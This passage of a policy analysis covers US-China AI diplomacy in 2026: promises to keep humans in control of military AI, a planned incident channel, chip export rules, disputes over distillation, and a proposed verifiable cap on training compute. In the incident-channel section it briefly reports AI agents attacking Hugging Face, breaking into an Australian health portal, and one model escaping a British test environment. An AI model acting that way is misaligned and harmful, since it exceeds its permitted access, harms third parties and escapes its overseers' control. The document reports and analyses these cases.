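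Xinhua's account of the same meeting is more general and does not mention military decisions. In it, Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more, guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Xinhua had reported similar remarks from Xi after the two leaders' September meeting in Washington, when he wanted people to keep control of AI technology and both countries to prevent its misuse. Rediff (2026) printed Bessent's version and Xinhua's November wording together, but reported Bessent's as what the two presidents had agreed.

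Xi's earlier agreement with President Biden, in Lima in November 2024, was clearer. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* quotes the White House as saying that both leaders affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also stressed the need to develop military AI carefully. The official Chinese summary included the same point about nuclear weapons.

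| Meeting | Source of the wording | What people must control or decide |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | White House, echoed in the Chinese summary | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Washington, September 2026 | Xinhua | AI technology in general |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Bessent, speaking to CNBC | Any military decision by AI, and major military actions |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Xinhua | AI in general, at all times |

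Bessent's three phrases mean different things. If people must be involved in "any" military decision, both countries may already be breaking the agreement, because many weapons have fully automated modes, as *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* points out. Warships, for example, carry guns that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically. If the rule covers only "major" actions, the governments still have to define "major", as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes. If a person only has to be involved in launching an operation, a general could approve a campaign and then let software choose every target.

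Trump's account suggests that the presidents did not discuss such details. 張 (2026), in *特朗普：APEC之行意義重大 周五將白宮召開記者會*, reports that Trump told NBC they had agreed it would be good to have some minimum limits. Asked what the minimum was, he said they had not discussed definitions. At a press conference the next day, he spoke of "joint guardrails", according to Frudd.

Xinhua's omission does not prove that Bessent was wrong. Beijing may regard the military point as private, or as part of Xi's general phrase. The party gives up little by using that phrase, because an army that must obey the party already has people in charge. China has also been careful about definitions before. In 2018 it supported a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it counted a weapon as fully autonomous only if, among other things, it could not be stopped once started. Few armies would want such a weapon,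 so the ban would have covered almost nothing China planned to build.

### Promises that nobody can check

The Lima statement is useful because it covers one decision that everyone can identify. But a leader can make that decision himself and still depend on a machine for the facts. The Pentagon's December 2025 report describes Chinese satellites that can reportedly detect a missile within 90 seconds of launch and get a warning to a command centre within three or four minutes. If software interprets the signal and recommends a response, the leader has only minutes to disagree.

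A government might also want its rival to think that no person could stop a nuclear response. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, argue that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. An enemy may doubt that a frightened president would retaliate, but it has less reason to doubt that a machine would. A state could then gain from openly breaking the Lima promise, or from pretending to break it.

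Neither statement provides for inspections. Satellite images can show missile silos, but not whether a drone waits for permission to fire, and a software update could change whether it does. Inspectors would have to read the code, which would reveal military secrets, as Katzke and Futerman concede about inspecting AI in general.

Human involvement can also be minimal. In 2024, Israeli intelligence officers told *+972 Magazine* that they had often spent about 20 seconds reviewing each person whom an AI system called Lavender had marked as a target in Gaza. The Israeli military denied that the system was a list of people it could attack. If the officers' account is right, a human was involved in each decision, but often only briefly, even in a country with elections and independent courts.

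The two governments have been reluctant to make even modest written commitments with other countries. At a February 2026 summit in Spain, both declined to sign a non-binding declaration on the responsible use of military AI that 35 countries endorsed.

### What would settle the question

If Horowitz is right about autocrats, machines should replace people first in the units a ruler would use against his own citizens, where soldiers are most likely to refuse orders. In China, these are the People's Armed Police and the troops around Beijing. If foreign rivalry matters more, autonomous weapons should appear first in the naval, air and missile forces that would fight over Taiwan. Researchers could test this by sorting CSET's collection of procurement notices by the buyer's role and checking which kind of unit seeks weapons that work without human approval. The secrecy of the most sensitive contracts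 would limit such a study, but it would affect both groups of units.

Researchers could also adapt Talmadge's approach and compare countries that have similar enemies but different risks of a coup. If rulers who fear their officers adopt autonomous weapons faster than secure rulers do, distrust is driving adoption. If the fearful rulers buy decision aids but keep autonomous weapons out of their units, their fear of losing command is stronger than their distrust of officers.

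For the Shenzhen agreement, both governments would first have to publish the same text, defining a major military action and what the human has to do. They could then record who approved each use of force. Every day, each side could send the other a digital fingerprint of its records, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed them. After a disputed attack, one side would hand over the relevant record, and the other could confirm that nobody had changed it since the fingerprint was sent. This would not prove that the record was accurate when it was written, or that the officer named in it had taken more than 20 seconds to decide.

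## What US-China talks and chip controls show about restraint

The promise about military decisions came out of a year of diplomacy in which Trump and Xi met three times, between May and November 2026, and AI came up each time. In the same months the United States tightened its controls on AI chips, and China drafted export controls of its own. So far the talks have produced nothing that slows either country down. That is what we would expect if neither government can leave the AI race, but also if both could slow down and didn't want to. The details of what they offered, sold and refused are therefore better evidence than the overall result.

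### From Geneva to the trade talks

American and Chinese officials first held talks devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, who later testified to the Senate for Anthropic, co-led the American delegation. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before President Biden left office.

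Trump and Xi revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026, when they agreed that their governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI (South China Morning Post, 2026). Liu (2026), of the Council on Foreign Relations, saw "a mutually useful ambiguity" in the wider agreement. She noted that both governments used the phrase "strategic stability" in their accounts of the summit, but Washington attached it to a package of deals and Beijing to a doctrine for the whole relationship.

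The first exchange on AI took place that September during the eighth round of the two countries' trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng had arranged the dialogue. Diplomats and security officials had held the Geneva talks. Trade negotiators have more power to make a deal, but they also have more to bargain over, so a dispute about tariffs or chips could now delay talks about AI accidents.

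### What the two governments wrote

Xi's state visit to Washington ended on 25 September. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the nearly identical texts on AI that the two governments published afterwards. Their accounts of the Shenzhen meeting in November differ much more.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks (September) | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
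| Their purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| New channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Shenzhen (November) | Trump, to reporters: "minimum guardrails", "joint guardrails" | Official account: more communication and coordination on safety risks, and AI always under human control |

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also announced that the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence". The Chinese text keeps "AI". The difference could matter if officials have to decide what an "SI incident" is, because outside the Trump administration superintelligence usually means a system that nobody has built yet. Neither text limits what a company or a government may build. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set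 up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs, although analysts valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from growing.

Bessent went a little further in a speech in New York on 10 November, saying he expected the two governments to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping the technology subject to human judgement. He also warned that both should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Testing before release is the most concrete subject either side has put forward, but comparing test methods does not oblige anyone to hold back a model that fails.

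After Shenzhen, Trump admitted that he and Xi had not defined the minimum. Frudd reports that he told Fox News both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" but that he would not accept rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". In a speech rejecting global regulation on the day of the meeting, he called the technology "almost completely good" with "some bad elements", according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. These remarks are compatible if he objects to a world regulator but not to a bargain between two presidents, though they also leave him free to reject any particular bargain.

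Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account, records an agreement to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole but does not mention guardrails. Washington had published no account of its own by the following day, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Because Xinhua does not mention a session of the AI dialogue, it is unclear whether the exchange that both governments had promised for November took place.

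Trump and Xi will probably meet again at the G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Dnews' *Ο Τραμπ δεν αναμένει τον Πούτιν στη Σύνοδο των G20 στη Φλόριντα*. The wider summit may not do much for AI. In *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*, Patrick (2026) reported in July that Washington had cut back the summit's agenda.

### What an incident channel would need

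The channel for incidents is the only new mechanism the two governments have agreed on. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need rules requiring its big AI companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other, and they would probably need technical staff to run the channel.

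Reporting duties come first because a government cannot warn anyone about an accident it has not heard of. Even the company responsible may not know. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July, but OpenAI did not realize until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. A 2025 California law gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger, but they report to the state, not the federal government. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cyber incidents within hours. That rule would cover a Chinese hospital whose computers had failed, but not necessarily a Chinese developer whose agent had escaped from a test and attacked an American hospital.

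The threshold for reporting an incident is hard to set. Triolo expects one trigger to be an AI agent that breaks into computers in either country. Under that rule, the Hugging Face attack would have counted, although attacker and victim were both American companies. An OpenAI agent's break-in at an Australian government health portal would not have counted, and neither would Kimi K3's escape from a British test environment. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyber attack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face attack might then have gone unreported, even though it was the year's clearest warning. A high threshold may delay warnings until after the damage is done, but a low one produces many alerts about minor failures, which officials may learn to ignore.

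Suppose an American AI agent disables a hospital in Shanghai. A useful message to Chinese engineers would include the addresses the agent is using, what it has changed and how to lock it out. But those details might also reveal an unrepaired flaw in widely used software, or how capable the model is. Triolo thinks the channel will last only if both sides can protect such information. Chinese officials would also have to decide whether to believe it was an accident, since a deliberate attacker could make the same claim. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, divides incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks using AI. She wants both leaders to hear quickly about any incident involving nuclear command systems.

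A hotline also helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US secretary of defence, although the two ministries had a hotline. Two days before Shenzhen, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement explained who would staff the AI channel or what would happen after an alert.

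Even a working communication channel would be weak evidence that a race can end. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 and went on adding nuclear weapons for more than twenty years. But a channel can keep an accident from turning into a war, which makes it worth having even if neither side slows down.

### Chips for sale and chips for rent

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines used to make them. A few weeks earlier its national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had said that staying a couple of generations ahead in such technology was no longer enough and that the United States needed "as large of a lead as possible". Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, designed slower versions that fell just inside the limits, and the administration lowered the limits a year later.

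The Trump administration has been less consistent. In April 2025 it blocked the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had made for China. That summer it allowed the H20 again in return for a share of the revenue, and in December it agreed to license sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing performance. The Straits Times reports that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence in November 2026, when Bessent said there had been a "paucity of orders" for it because China was trying to build its own chips.

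Neither government seems to be acting as if coming second would ruin it. The United States sold China a chip that could train large models, and China bought few. Bessent had a reason to play down the sales, since he was defending the policy. But China's internet regulator, the CAC, had already summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged security flaws in the H20, and officials discouraged companies from buying that chip. Beijing seems willing to give up computing power now so that Washington cannot cut it off later. A structural theorist can call this a longer, steadier race, but it still means that Beijing thinks it has time.

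The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security then tightened the controls on 15 November, four days before the Shenzhen meeting, with a rule on renting chips remotely. Chinese companies that could not import the best chips had been able to use them over the internet in data centres elsewhere. Now anyone who supplies chips to a data centre anywhere in the world needs a licence if they know that the data centre will give a company with a Chinese headquarters or parent more than a set amount of computing power. The same applies to companies from Russia, Iran and about twenty other places. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, as The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.

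The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is the number of trillions of operations a chip performs per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores 15,832, and the limit equals about 758 of these chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same figure, rounded. Running at 40 percent of their 16-bit peak, those chips would take about two years to repeat the largest known Chinese training run, which used 2 × 10^25 calculations. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough computing power to run a business or an experiment, but not enough to train a leading model. Splitting the training across several data centres would not raise the limit, because centres that share a workload count as one.

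The politics behind the rule suggest that the US government was not acting as a single player. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) argues that this wording shows how divided the government was over issuing the rule at all. The bureau had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export, and it had backed a bill to give itself the authority it now claims. The rule also came days after Nvidia's chief executive resigned in a scandal over alleged Chinese spying, an allegation Beijing calls groundless. The scandal involved a customer that officials had reportedly wanted to blacklist. Although rivalry with China explains why Washington controls chips, a quarrel inside the administration probably better explains the rule's timing.

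Bessent's department therefore led the talks on AI safety and also wrote the rule that most annoyed Beijing. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected to the rule, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), and NDTV reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Xi went ahead with the meeting anyway. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thinks Beijing sees Trump as its best protection against even harsher controls, which would give it a reason to keep talking that has little to do with AI safety.

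### The dispute over copying

Chip controls do not stop a company from training its model on the answers of a rival's model, a technique called distillation. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek doing this. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. These are a competitor's figures, and outsiders cannot check them. The accusation is plausible because distillation is cheap and well understood, but it does not show how much of any Chinese model's ability came from Claude.

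In July, Asia Times (2026) expected intellectual property protection to be near the top of the agenda when Xi came to Washington, but the September texts on the dialogue and the channel do not mention it. That may be a missed chance, because the two governments' interests partly overlap. Washington dislikes what Chinese companies take from American models, and Beijing has reason to dislike those companies sending their users' questions to the models. The CAC is reportedly investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot did this with Claude. Each government could forbid such traffic for its own reasons, and American companies could check their own records to see whether it stopped.

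A deal to stop copying could also give American companies time to be careful without losing ground. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers would be about seven months further behind without American work to follow. That estimate covers published ideas as well as copied answers, but if copying accounts for even part of the seven months, stopping it would give American companies some extra weeks or months. Beijing would want something in return for giving up that advantage.

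### The race as an argument against rules

In the United States, politicians and companies regularly cite China when they oppose AI rules at home. In his December 2025 executive order against state AI laws, Trump described a race with adversaries and said excessive state regulation would hold the country back. In September 2026 he dismissed fears for human survival as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, according to ChinaTechNews. After Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that "any SI-based attack that you see" came from Chinese models, although OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face four months earlier. He said the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier.

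This argument does not always win. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, although the ban's supporters had said it would help the country beat China. California passed its law on incident reporting two months later. If the race really left no choice, such rules should have been much harder to pass. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that, after Shenzhen, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House, called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development.

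Beijing makes a similar accusation against the United States. Chinese leaders and state media called Amodei's warnings "fearmongering" meant to give the United States the advantage. In July, Chinese commentators also wrote that Washington wanted talks on AI because it feared it was losing. The same slowdown cannot give both countries the advantage, so at least one side must be wrong.

Chinese officials, however, mostly use the argument against American controls and seldom, at least in public, against safety rules at home. They loosened their draft rules on generative AI in 2023 partly because their companies had fallen behind, but they did so within the bureaucracy, without having to defeat a bill. An American president who wants to stop a popular law has to persuade people, and competition with China is an effective argument. Some of the race talk in Washington may therefore reflect the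 need to win public support in a democracy rather than how frightened leaders are.

### What each view predicted

The past year's events fit the structural view fairly well. Its defenders would have expected talks that required neither side to give anything up, a hotline, tighter chip controls and no limits on AI itself, and that is what happened. The sale of H200 chips to China is hardest for them to explain. They can say that Washington wanted the money and hoped to keep China dependent on American chips, but if relative power comes first, they should not have expected the sale.

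Washington gave advocates of a democratic lead the tighter chip rules they asked for but refused to slow down, whereas Amodei wants a large lead partly so that democracies can go slower. Advocates also expect a lead to give Washington leverage. Beijing did enter talks while it was behind, but it has made no known concession on AI. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. If he is right, a larger lead might make a deal easier, or it might make Beijing more determined to build its own chips, as its weak demand for the H200 already suggests.

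Those who think political control holds authoritarian states back say less about diplomacy. A party that fears what it cannot control should want to keep AI under human control, and Xi calls for this at every meeting, but he has not had to give up anything to do so.

The year's evidence was mixed for people who think the race is overstated. They predicted that China would not behave like a country facing ruin, and its chip purchases support that. They also argue that governments could restrain AI if they tried, but this is untested because neither government has publicly offered the other a specific limit on how powerful its models may become. McGuire thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship allows, but without such an offer, this is an informed guess.

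### An offer that would test both governments

Lawyers in both countries could start from a threshold of 10^26 calculations. California's 2025 law covers models trained with more than that, and China's draft export controls use the same figure. On the assumptions used above for rented chips, finishing a training run of that size in 100 days would take about 29,000 H100s. With cooling, they would draw roughly 40 megawatts, about as much as 30,000 American homes. Inspectors could find a site that large, but they would need access to its records to know what it was being used for.

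A cap on training runs at 10^26 operations would be a poor test of restraint today. The largest known Chinese run is a fifth of that size, so only American companies would have to stop, and if Washington refused, that would show little except that the terms were lopsided. A fairer offer would require both sides to give something up. The United States could agree to hold its largest runs at a fixed size for six months, losing part of its lead. China could agree not to exceed the same size, to admit inspectors to its biggest data centres, and to withhold the weights of any model that could attack computer systems on its own. American data centres would have to admit inspectors as well.

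If both governments accepted and the inspectors confirmed that they had kept to the terms, the claim that neither can leave the race would be false, at least for those six months. If one refused after the other had accepted, and objected only to the inspectors, it would be showing distrust, which better verification might reduce. If it accepted the inspectors but still refused the limit, it would be showing that it wanted to win, which a hotline or shared test would not change.
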